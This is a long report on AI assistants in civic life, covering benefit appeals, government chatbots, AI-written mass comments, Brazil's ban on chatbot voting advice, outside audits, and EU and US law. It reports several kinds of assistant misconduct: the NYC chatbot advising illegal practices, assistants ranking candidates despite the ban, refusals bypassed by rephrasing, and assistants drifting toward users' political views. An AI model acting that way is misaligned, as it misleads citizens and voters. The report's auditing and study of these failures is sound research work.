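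The model and the human coders agreed on a message's purpose only 64% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little. The gap between practical requests and opinions is much too wide to come from classification errors, and it remained when Zu left out government services, document work and legal help.

In WildChat, political content appeared in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that people work through political problems step by step, but longer conversations also have more chances to include a political message. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would include one, so the rise alone is weak evidence for Zu's reading.

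Only WildChat records users' locations. Politics came up in 5.8% of conversations from Sub-Saharan Africa, 4.7% from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2.3% from North America. In nearly 70% of the political messages from Sub-Saharan Africa, users were seeking information. Assistants may be replacing sources that are scarce, expensive or censored, or people who use such a service in a country where few use AI may be unusually interested in politics. The data cannot separate these two explanations.

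The tone of American conversations changed when The Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November. Zu compared conversations shortly before and after the call, assuming that any change would otherwise have been gradual. Among US political conversations, the share in which users took a position jumped by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language by 6.4 points. Users who took positions also used more hostile language. Outside the US, people brought up politics slightly more often, but their tone did not detectably change. The American jump was just as large in conversations about political subjects other than the election. The effect also appeared when Zu moved the cutoff six hours earlier, so overnight results probably contributed.

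None of the three collections represents all users, let alone all citizens. The people in them chose to use a service that would release their chats, to compare models, or to publish a link. Someone who wants help with a letter about her debts has good reason to avoid all three, so such requests are probably more common in private chats than in Zu's data.

### Administrative burden

Public policy scholars use "administrative burden" to mean the difficulty of dealing with the state. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three parts. Learning costs are the effort of finding out which rules apply. Compliance costs are the time and money that forms, documents and appointments take. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's own affairs.

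These costs keep people from help they are entitled to. Jo and colleagues cite research on SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in which about half of eligible people believed they were ineligible. Among people who probably qualified but did not take part, 27% cited stigma. In terms of the capability approach, these people have a right to assistance but lack the real opportunity to use it.

An assistant can reduce all three costs, but it can also make mistakes at each step. Suppose Denise, who cares for her mother in Leeds, gets a letter refusing her Carer's Allowance on the grounds that she provides too few hours of care.

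1. She photographs the letter and asks what it means. The assistant can put the reason into plain words. If it picks out the wrong reason, she will write a page proving something the office never doubted. She can check its reading by phoning the benefits office or asking for a written statement of reasons.
2. She asks whether to challenge the decision. For most benefits the first step is a "mandatory reconsideration", in which the office looks at the whole claim again. GOV.UK's *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)* warns that payments may then rise, fall or stop. Denise receives nothing, so she has little to lose. Someone who gets a small award and wants a larger one could lose it, and a flattering assistant might encourage that person to go ahead. Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision* recommends seeing an adviser first in case of doubt.
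3. She asks how long she has. The usual limit is one month, and as Turn2us' *Challenging Department for Work and Pensions benefit decisions* points out, it runs from the date on the letter. If the letter has the date 3 March and arrives on 10 March, she has until 3 April. An assistant that counts from the day it arrived would make her a week late. If she asks for written reasons and the statement has the date 28 March, GOV.UK's guidance gives her 14 days from then, until 11 April. An assistant that knows only the one-month rule would tell her on 5 April that she had missed her chance. Even a late request can succeed if illness or bereavement caused the delay.
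4. She asks for a draft. The assistant can order her facts and match them to the reason for the refusal. The danger is a convincing detail that she never gave it, such as a number of hours. She would be signing a false statement to a public office, and if the office noticed, it might doubt the true parts as well.
5. If the office refuses again, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. She then needs the notice with the result of the reconsideration, according to Age UK's *How to challenge a benefit decision*. Decisions by local councils skip the reconsideration stage, so an assistant that confuses the two procedures could cost her weeks.

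Errors that discourage people are the hardest to detect. An official who reads a weak request from Denise may ask for more evidence, but if the assistant wrongly tells her that she is too late, she sends nothing and nobody learns of the mistake. It would therefore be safest for the assistant to quote the deadline from the letter she received, which has to include it, and tell her to ask the office before giving up.

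Jo and colleagues interviewed ten people who had applied for SNAP and been refused at least once. Participants used a simulated rejection letter to try a GPT-4o assistant with access to the official policy manual. Some expected to speak more freely to a machine than to a caseworker because they would feel less watched. This could matter to someone like Ruth, who has had bad experiences with officials. But nine of the ten had a university or professional degree, the letter was not their own, and participants often chose between the assistant and a caseworker without evidence of which was more accurate.

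Giving chatbots to caseworkers may be safer, since caseworkers can recognise some mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) notes that nonprofit caseworkers often guide clients through a dozen or more programmes. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, reports that it improved their accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot, however, use tended to decline over time. Chatbots for caseworkers also do not help people who never reach a caseworker.

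### Assistants that governments run

The British government opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of its app in May 2026, though each has to opt in. The chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude and answers only from the guidance published on GOV.UK. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) summarises two pilots with more than 10,000 users. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, counting an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Unanswered questions are less worrying than wrong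 answers, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

According to the same summary, 73% of surveyed app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed only 45 survey responses, so these shares represent about 33 and 29 people, and the true figures could easily be more than ten points higher or lower.

Outsiders found errors soon after the launch. In May, LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, put common tax questions to the chatbot. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) describes a correct and helpful answer about savings interest. But the chatbot also said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, although such a gift can be taxed. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to pay back their winter fuel payment, it began with "No" and mentioned only further down that the rule depends on total income.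 LITRG's sample was small, but the winter fuel answer shows how a response can be defensible as a whole and still mislead people who read only the first line.

GOV.UK Chat also cannot see a person's claim, so it could tell Denise the general deadline but not why the office refused her. Some pilot users wanted an adviser with access to their records, and the service plans to pass such users on to staff. In August 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental.

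General assistants answer similar questions without being limited to official guidance. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 questions and answers that another model had generated from GOV.UK pages. The models were competitive with one another, but their accuracy varied widely from question to question and they rarely declined to answer. The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that led the work, reports that one model misstated who can claim Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where that grant does not exist. Accuracy fell when the researchers made models answer more briefly, which is a problem for slow readers, who need short answers most. The tested models are older or smaller than today's best.

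New York City's experience was much worse. In 2023 the city added an AI chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to MyCity, its online portal for services and benefits. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024, it advised them to break the law. Wilkins recounts that it said employers could take part of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, although the city had banned cashless stores in 2020. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* adds that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. In such cases the error may benefit the person who asks while it harms a worker or tenant who never saw the chat.

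The city kept the chatbot online with a more prominent warning that users should check its answers. The warning offered little protection, because a shop owner who needed to ask was unlikely to know which answers to doubt. Nearly two years later, auditors still found the chatbot unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how it refused a question about business rubbish and then answered the same question in detail. It gave no useful reply to a question about a summer programme for a "kid 5 year old" but answered when auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Such sensitivity to word order puts people with limited English at a disadvantage.

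The auditors and the city also disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's performance. Of 70 users who rated answers in July and August 2025, 50 (71%) gave negative ratings. The city preferred to divide negative ratings by all answers, which gave about 2%. The first figure overstates dissatisfaction if annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and the second counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. On accuracy, the city claimed more than 95%, while the auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August from the number of questions asked. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, had decided to close the chatbot.

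### Letters that cost nothing to write

Officials have long treated letters as evidence of how much people care about an issue, because writing one takes effort. That evidence is weaker when an AI assistant writes the letter.

In a 2020 experiment described in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators could tell AI-written letters from human ones. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from these to write its own. The researchers sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 US state legislators. The reply rate for GPT-3's emails was only two percentage points lower. The difference was not significant on three issues, and was about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

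GPT-3 made mistakes that revealed that a machine had written the text, such as a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who was "a single father". Current models seldom make such mistakes, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Another limitation is that it measured replies, which officials may send out of courtesy without changing their minds.

Mass campaigns were possible without AI. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, but only 6% were unique, which made the fraud easy to spot. Software that words every message differently removes this sign of fraud.

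In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted in Government Technology, reports that agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the vote.

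It is less clear how many of the comments were fake. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and five responded. Two confirmed their message and three said they knew nothing about it. Five answers are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false, though even three such cases are serious. CiviClick's chief executive said that the campaign had contacted over half a million people, so 20,000 messages would mean that about 4% responded, which is not implausible. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what the AI did. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and the opposition of almost 40 local governments.

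A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the air district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business-backed group. District staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate both campaigns, according to *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (CleanTechnica, 2026).

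The serious accusation in both cases is that people's names appeared under messages they had not sent. A pensioner who asks an assistant to put her objection into good English is sending her own message, but her letter may look just like the forgeries.

### How offices respond

Public offices are starting to sort their mail automatically. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, the MP for Northampton South describes receiving more than 500 emails a week, from template campaigns to complex legal problems. In the House of Commons in November 2025, Chi Onwurah complained of an inbox full of lobbyist spam and messages from Russian and Chinese bots. Parliament's digital service is working with members on ways to filter and prioritise correspondence, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology*. Data in Government's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog*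 (2026) describes a tool civil servants built to write realistic fake emails, so that teams can develop software for the backlog without using real people's messages.

Some MPs object to automated replies. Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told Zoe Crowther of PoliticsHome that using ChatGPT for constituents' letters "makes a mockery" of an MP's role. Yet MPs may themselves be adding to the volume of AI-written text. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written parliamentary questions doubled in 2025 and that Commons clerks blamed AI. Government departments have to answer these questions, which takes staff time away from other work.

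### One citizen and everyone

A tool that helps one person get a hearing may help nobody once everyone uses it. Suppose a councillor's office can read 100 letters a week with care and usually gets 80. If Ruth writes for the first time, with an assistant's help, the office can read her letter without neglecting anyone else's. If easier drafting raises the number to 400 and the office picks 100 at random, each letter has a one-in-four chance of a careful reading. Ruth is still better off than when she did not write, but Clara, who always wrote, used to be sure of a careful reading. The result could be fairer, because the office hears from a wider range of people. If a campaign then sends 20,000 letters, the chance falls to about one in 200 for both.

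Letters that matter mainly by their number, such as objections to a proposed rule, lose the most value when many people use assistants to write them. Denise's request concerns one claim, which the office has to decide and whose facts an official can check. A thousand other requests may delay hers, but they do not make its facts less true. An assistant's help with a benefit claim or a broken street light should therefore keep most of its value when many people use it, while help with a general letter of protest will probably lose value quickly.

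Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, and mention software that detects machine-written text with close to 90% accuracy. If that rate held for human letters too, the software would wrongly flag about one in ten of them. Worse, it would correctly flag Ruth's letter as machine-written, even though the complaint is entirely her own. Offices need to know whether a letter expresses the views of a real constituent, and they can't determine that from its style.

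Checking with the sender is a better test. The Southern California agency tried this only after the flood of messages had arrived, and hardly anyone replied. An office could instead ask each sender to confirm by text message or phone, but each extra step adds to the sender's burden. Confirming would take Clara a minute, whereas Ruth, who already expects nothing from officials, might give up. Calling back a random sample of senders would put most of the work on the office's own staff.

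## Election law, company rules and outside audits

What an AI assistant tells voters about the parties depends on election law and on the rules AI companies set for their own products, and outside testers check whether assistants follow either. Public offices have no say in this, though they can decide how to handle letters that an assistant helped to write. In the clearest case, Brazil banned AI assistants from giving voting advice seven months before its general election of 4 October 2026, and several groups then tested whether the assistants complied.

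### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises elections, judges disputes about them and issues detailed regulations before each one. On 2 March 2026 its seven judges unanimously amended the rules on election advertising. The amending resolution, *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), forbids companies that offer AI systems to "rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns or parties, even if the user asks them to. It also forbids them to express opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly". Nunes Marques, the judge who presented the text, said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

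The resolution also covers fabricated media. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court banned altered content on social media from 72 hours before the election until 24 hours after it. The ban covers new AI-made material that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. The fake Trump video from the South African groups would have broken this rule in Brazil.

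Brazil's election advertising rules exempt messages that people send one another privately or in restricted groups. Users may urge relatives on WhatsApp to vote for someone, but the assistant in the same app may not recommend a candidate.

The scope of the ban is less clear. *Boca de IA* (2026), by the research centre Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), points out that the meaning of the four verbs is uncertain and that there is no settled case law yet. Any list of candidates has to start with someone, and an assistant that lists them in poll order could be ranking them or just reporting the polls. An accurate but unflattering account of a candidate's record might count as indirect disfavour. The ban also covers "equivalent technology", which might include a voting advice application that ranks parties with a published formula.

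### Compliance plans

The resolution sets no specific penalty for an assistant that recommends a candidate. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but the amount is not fixed in advance and companies could contest it (The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box*, 2026).

The court relies instead on compliance plans, in which companies explain how they will follow the rules. In Ordinance 463 of 27 July, TSE (2026) set out the requirements:

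- Companies whose services have more than five million monthly users in Brazil must file a plan, and the court can ask smaller but influential ones for a simplified version.
- A plan for a chatbot must describe the safeguards against favouring candidates or recommending a vote, and the defences against users who try to get around them.
- The company must test these safeguards before and during the election period.
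- Each measure needs a deadline and an expected result. General promises do not count, and the company's word alone is not proof.
- The plans were due on 16 August, and a final report on how the company carried out its plan is due on 19 December.

Each plan has a public layer and a restricted one that only designated court staff may read. Companies must publish what each measure does and an overall figure for its results. But the specific results of the safeguard tests stay in the restricted layer, and the December report need not include them, so voters may not learn how often the safeguards fail.

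If a company files no plan, the court names it publicly, demands the information directly and denies it the registration required to sell paid promotion of political content. OpenAI accepts no political adverts, so the last penalty has little effect on it.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed on the day of the deadline, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to promote political positions, automated systems look for prohibited requests, and staff review some flagged cases. For example, ChatGPT should refuse to write messages urging a group of voters to support a candidate, but it may summarise the election rules. OpenAI promises "adequate treatment" of requests to rank candidates, which is much vaguer than the court's ban.

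The plan also excludes content from other companies' apps that run inside ChatGPT, including any rankings of candidates. OpenAI argues that it neither generates nor controls this content. A user who sees such a ranking in the ChatGPT window may not notice that it comes from another company's app.

### Seven months of tests

ITS Rio first tested seven assistants in March, before the ban took effect. Its researchers opened a new free account with each assistant and asked each question in a new conversation. They asked whom to vote for as president, who would be the best president for health, crime or the economy, and who was the best candidate for governor in five states. They also asked whether voting in Brazil was trustworthy. They counted an answer as a ranking if it put candidates in order on any basis.

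Six of the seven assistants ranked candidates. Perplexity denied that a presidential election would take place in 2026, and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek listed a civil society organisation as a presidential candidate.

In April, weeks after the ban, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" were, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" favoured Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running for president, and Romeu Zema, a former governor. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth. His main rival in the polls, Flávio Bolsonaro, came last or did not appear. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates.

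ITS Rio repeated its test in May with almost the same questions. The second round of ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives these results:

| Assistant | Answers that ranked candidates, March | Answers that ranked candidates, May | Answers that referred to official sources, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 17% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 33% |
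| Grok | 100% | 82% | 17% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 50% |

The average share of answers with a ranking rose from 66% to 78%, which ITS Rio notes is the opposite of what the ban should have achieved. But without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced the model behind its assistant in early April, which probably explains the increase better than anything the court did.

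The other changes are hard to interpret because the samples are small. The May percentages are consistent with eleven scored answers per assistant, so a single answer moves the result by nine points. Claude's rise from 17% to 55% is a change from roughly two answers in March to six in May. Even if its tendency to rank had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The results give little sign that the ban changed much in its first two months, and they do not show that it backfired.

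The category also combines very different answers. Claude declined to say who the best presidential candidate was, then described polls in which Lula led. Perplexity, asked about the governorship of São Paulo, named the "strongest" candidate and cited odds from Polymarket, a foreign betting site. Brazil had banned election betting contracts in April. Grok advised voters to regard Ronaldo Caiado, a presidential hopeful, as having the best proven record of reducing violence in a state. Only Grok's answer is clearly a recommendation. The eleven scored answers apparently also include the reply to "Who are the candidates for president?", which no assistant could answer usefully without listing names in some order.

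The campaign organisation Eko tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI between 24 June and 1 July, Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. Eko's researchers invented a right-wing voter, a progressive voter and one with no stated preferences, and asked the same 25 questions for each. Meta AI was partly or wholly wrong in 24% of its answers, ChatGPT and Grok in 12%, and Gemini in 8%. Some assistants recommended candidates, and some answers changed with the voter's political profile.

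By September, the authorities disagreed about how serious the problem was. Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* reports that electoral prosecutors had opened an inquiry into whether AI companies were breaking the rules and had asked the court what it learned in its meetings with the companies. On 2 September, the court's unit for countering disinformation told the prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasts this assessment with a new study of eight chatbots. The chatbots mostly got the facts about the election right but cast doubt on Brazil's voting machines. They refused to choose a candidate, though the right prompt could get them to do so.

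The unit and the outside testers may both have described accurately what they saw. Companies had filed their plans in August and may have tightened their safeguards since the earlier tests. A tester who stops at the first refusal and one who rephrases the question can also reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant. Mia Taylor in Los Angeles got a recommendation from Claude by rephrasing her question.

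Brazil voted a week after The Brazilian Report's article appeared. The companies' own accounts of how their safeguards worked during the campaign are due on 19 December.

### Whether a refusal helps voters

Several Brazilian civil society groups had asked for the ban. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, welcome it on behalf of the free-expression organisation ARTIGO 19 and the research groups Aláfia Lab and IRIS. They argue that people with little media literacy may trust wrong answers that nobody else sees, and cite a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used AI chatbots as a source of information.

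They criticized other parts of the resolution, worrying that compliance plans might remain secret and that only companies selling political promotion would have to file one. The July ordinance largely met both concerns by requiring plans to include a public section and by covering companies that sell no such promotion.

They also object to a rule that lets a judge shift the burden of proof in cases about AI-made content, so that the accused has to show that the content is lawful. A campaign could use this rule to attack a genuine video, because someone who filmed a rally on a phone may have no record proving that AI wasn't involved. They add that the 72-hour rule seems to overlap with a 2024 ban on deepfakes, whose scope the courts have not yet settled.

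None of this shows whether refusing to give voting advice leaves some voters worse off. The case for refusal is strong as long as assistants make the kind of mistakes AFP found. ChatGPT's first choice, Tarcísio de Freitas, was not on the presidential ballot. Audits in Denmark, the Netherlands and Hungary found similar faults.

But refusals hurt some people more than others. Clara can read the manifestos without an assistant, while Ruth may have nobody else to ask. In the German study of Gemini's advice, the predicted benefit was largest for people with the least interest in politics. In March, Meta AI was the only assistant that never ranked candidates, but it also gave no links to official sources or news reports. It offered to look up the candidates' proposals, which is useful only to people who know what to ask next.

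A refusal can come with more help than this. In May, DeepSeek ranked candidates half as often as in March and referred to official sources about twice as often. But advice to visit the court's website and compare programmes still leaves Ruth to do the research, using mobile data she may not have.

A better rule would separate recommending from informing. If a user asks whom to vote for as president, an assistant could list every registered candidate in random order and summarise what each one's official programme promises on the subject the user cares about. Candidates already file these programmes with the court. This would help voters evaluate the options while leaving the decision to them. It would not work for Congress, because a large state can have hundreds of candidates for the lower house and few people would read the full list. To be useful there, an assistant would have to select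 some names, which the ban on prioritising candidates forbids.

### European Union law

The EU does not ban voting advice, but its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk. The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, and their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and ensure accuracy.

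Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider gives it, for example in instructions and advertising. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for writing, studying and programming, so ChatGPT probably falls outside the category even when a user asks it how to vote. The category would include a chatbot that a party builds to win over voters. A party that builds such a chatbot on a general assistant takes on the provider's duties, because it gives the assistant a new purpose.

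This leaves a gap, because an assistant's influence does not depend on its maker's intent. Millions of people use ChatGPT, while perhaps few voters will ever open a party's chatbot. The Digital Omnibus amendment has also postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to December 2027, after France's next presidential election.

Since February 2025, another part of the Act has banned every AI system from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This could cover a hidden instruction to steer users politically, but only if the steering causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Hidden steering barely moved opinions in the basic income experiment, so a regulator would struggle to prove harm to any one user. The Act also does not make clear how to assess a small shift among millions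 of voters.

Developers of the most capable general models have an additional duty to assess large-scale risks, and the EU's code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. The duty applies to the companies behind the main assistants whatever their products are for, but it is meant for severe risks and would hardly cover an assistant that recommends the wrong party by mistake.

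The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to elections, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. These rules also cover assistants that are part of those services, such as Grok on X or the AI summaries in Google's search results.

A standalone assistant is harder to classify. The law defines platforms as services that publicly spread what users post, while ChatGPT mostly writes text for one person at a time. But its search function resembles a search engine, and in 2025 OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly EU users, far above the threshold. The European Commission is responsible for designating such services. Even after a designation, it would be difficult to say where the search engine ends, since ChatGPT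 may answer one question about a party from a web search and the next from its training.

### United States law

The United States has no federal rule like Brazil's. No federal law forbids AI assistants from recommending candidates or requires them to give accurate voting information. A ban on recommendations would face a serious constitutional obstacle, because the First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to machine-generated text, but a government order limiting what an assistant may say about candidates would restrict both the company that makes it and the users who want to hear the answer.

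In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its restrictions on automated calls apply to AI-generated voices. Many states also have laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates. These rules target people who set out to deceive voters, and do not help someone whose assistant gives the wrong registration deadline by mistake.

The federal government has influence over AI companies as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not regulate what companies offer the public, but a company may prefer not to maintain a separate model for the government. The order also gives the party in power some say over what counts as neutral.

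### Company rules and even-handedness tests

AI companies' own rules matter most for American voters. In 2026 their main elements were directing people to reliable sources, declining to recommend candidates, and testing for political bias.

In its plan for Brazil, OpenAI promises links to sources and live vote counts from The Associated Press, as in the United States. The plan also describes company-wide limits on campaigning. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal memos or to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to send personalised messages to voters, run a public campaign chatbot or write fake letters from constituents.

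Anthropic combines its goal of balanced answers with the TurboVote banner for American voters. Google handles election questions differently across its products. Its search engine had begun to answer them with links alone, but in May its assistant Gemini still ranked candidates in 91% of its answers about Brazil. Google told AFP that Gemini's answers follow from users' prompts and do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

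Meta AI shows how easily such a practice can end. Meta changed the model, and by May the assistant had stopped refusing, whether or not Meta intended that. Voters had no reason to notice the update.

The Brazilian results also show that assistants can direct people to sources in different ways. Every ChatGPT answer in May cited a source, but only 17% referred to official sources, and others relied on news sites, Wikipedia or an educational website. Gemini mentioned the electoral courts most often but gave no links to them.

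Companies also test their models for bias. ITS Rio cites two such tests from late 2025, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. OpenAI's test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political angles, to check for problems such as one-sided coverage or the model presenting political opinions as its own. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests that approach the same issue from opposite sides, then compares the answers on quality, mention of counterarguments, and refusals. A model scores poorly if it writes a spirited essay for one party and a brief, hesitant one for its rival.

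Paired requests are a good way to detect unequal treatment because nobody has to decide which side is right, but they work best with two sides. An assistant could treat Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro identically and ignore the other candidates. In May, few assistants mentioned the presidential hopefuls of Brazil's smallest parties. The European audits found assistants favouring one party within a political camp, which a test that compares left with right would also miss. The companies choose the questions and publish the scores themselves, so the results are most useful when outsiders can repeat the test.

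### What an outside audit can detect

Outside audits are good at finding faults that are frequent and easy to see. Testers can compare an assistant's answers with the law, check whether it names the right party when given that party's positions, and repeat the questions after an update. They can do this without the company's help, which is how AFP could show within weeks that three assistants were not complying with the ban.

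Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose an assistant recommends a candidate in one conversation out of 20. An auditor who asks twelve questions once each, as ITS Rio did in May, would have a 54% chance of seeing no recommendation. With 60 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. Across a million conversations, the same assistant would recommend a candidate about 50,000 times.

Audits before and after a new rule also need a comparison case that the rule does not cover. ITS Rio's two rounds cannot separate the effect of the ban from that of model updates, because both happened in the same two months. ITS Rio could have asked the same assistants the same questions about another country's election. If rankings had become rarer for Brazil but not for the other country, the ban, rather than a model update, would be the likely reason.

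The most serious limitation is that audits with fresh accounts leave out personal history, so an assistant can score well while its regular users get different answers. ITS Rio used fresh accounts so that earlier chats would not affect the results. This makes its test easy to repeat, but many real voters have used their assistant for months. Eko's invented voters got different answers to the same questions, and in the *AI Pandering* audit, assistants drifted towards the user's view in most longer conversations.

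Testers can add user profiles, but this quickly increases the number of answers they have to read. Putting twelve questions to seven assistants under three profiles, with ten repetitions, produces 2,520 answers. Three profiles are still a crude substitute for the variety of real users, and a model may classify a profile that a researcher types in as a test.

Companies could find such faults more easily because they have the real conversations, except those in private modes they cannot read, such as Meta's Incognito Chat. Brazil's ordinance lets the court carry out technical audits and examine restricted documents, so it can check what companies report about themselves. The public would still depend on the court to disclose its findings.

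Researchers could also collect evidence from voters by asking a few thousand volunteers to put one standard question to their own assistant, from their usual account, and send in the answer with a short survey about their politics. Comparing the answers given to left-wing and right-wing users would reveal personalisation that tests with fresh accounts cannot. Volunteers would not be typical of all voters. The answers might also reveal things about them that they did not mean to share, so the researchers would have to let them read and edit each answer before sending it.
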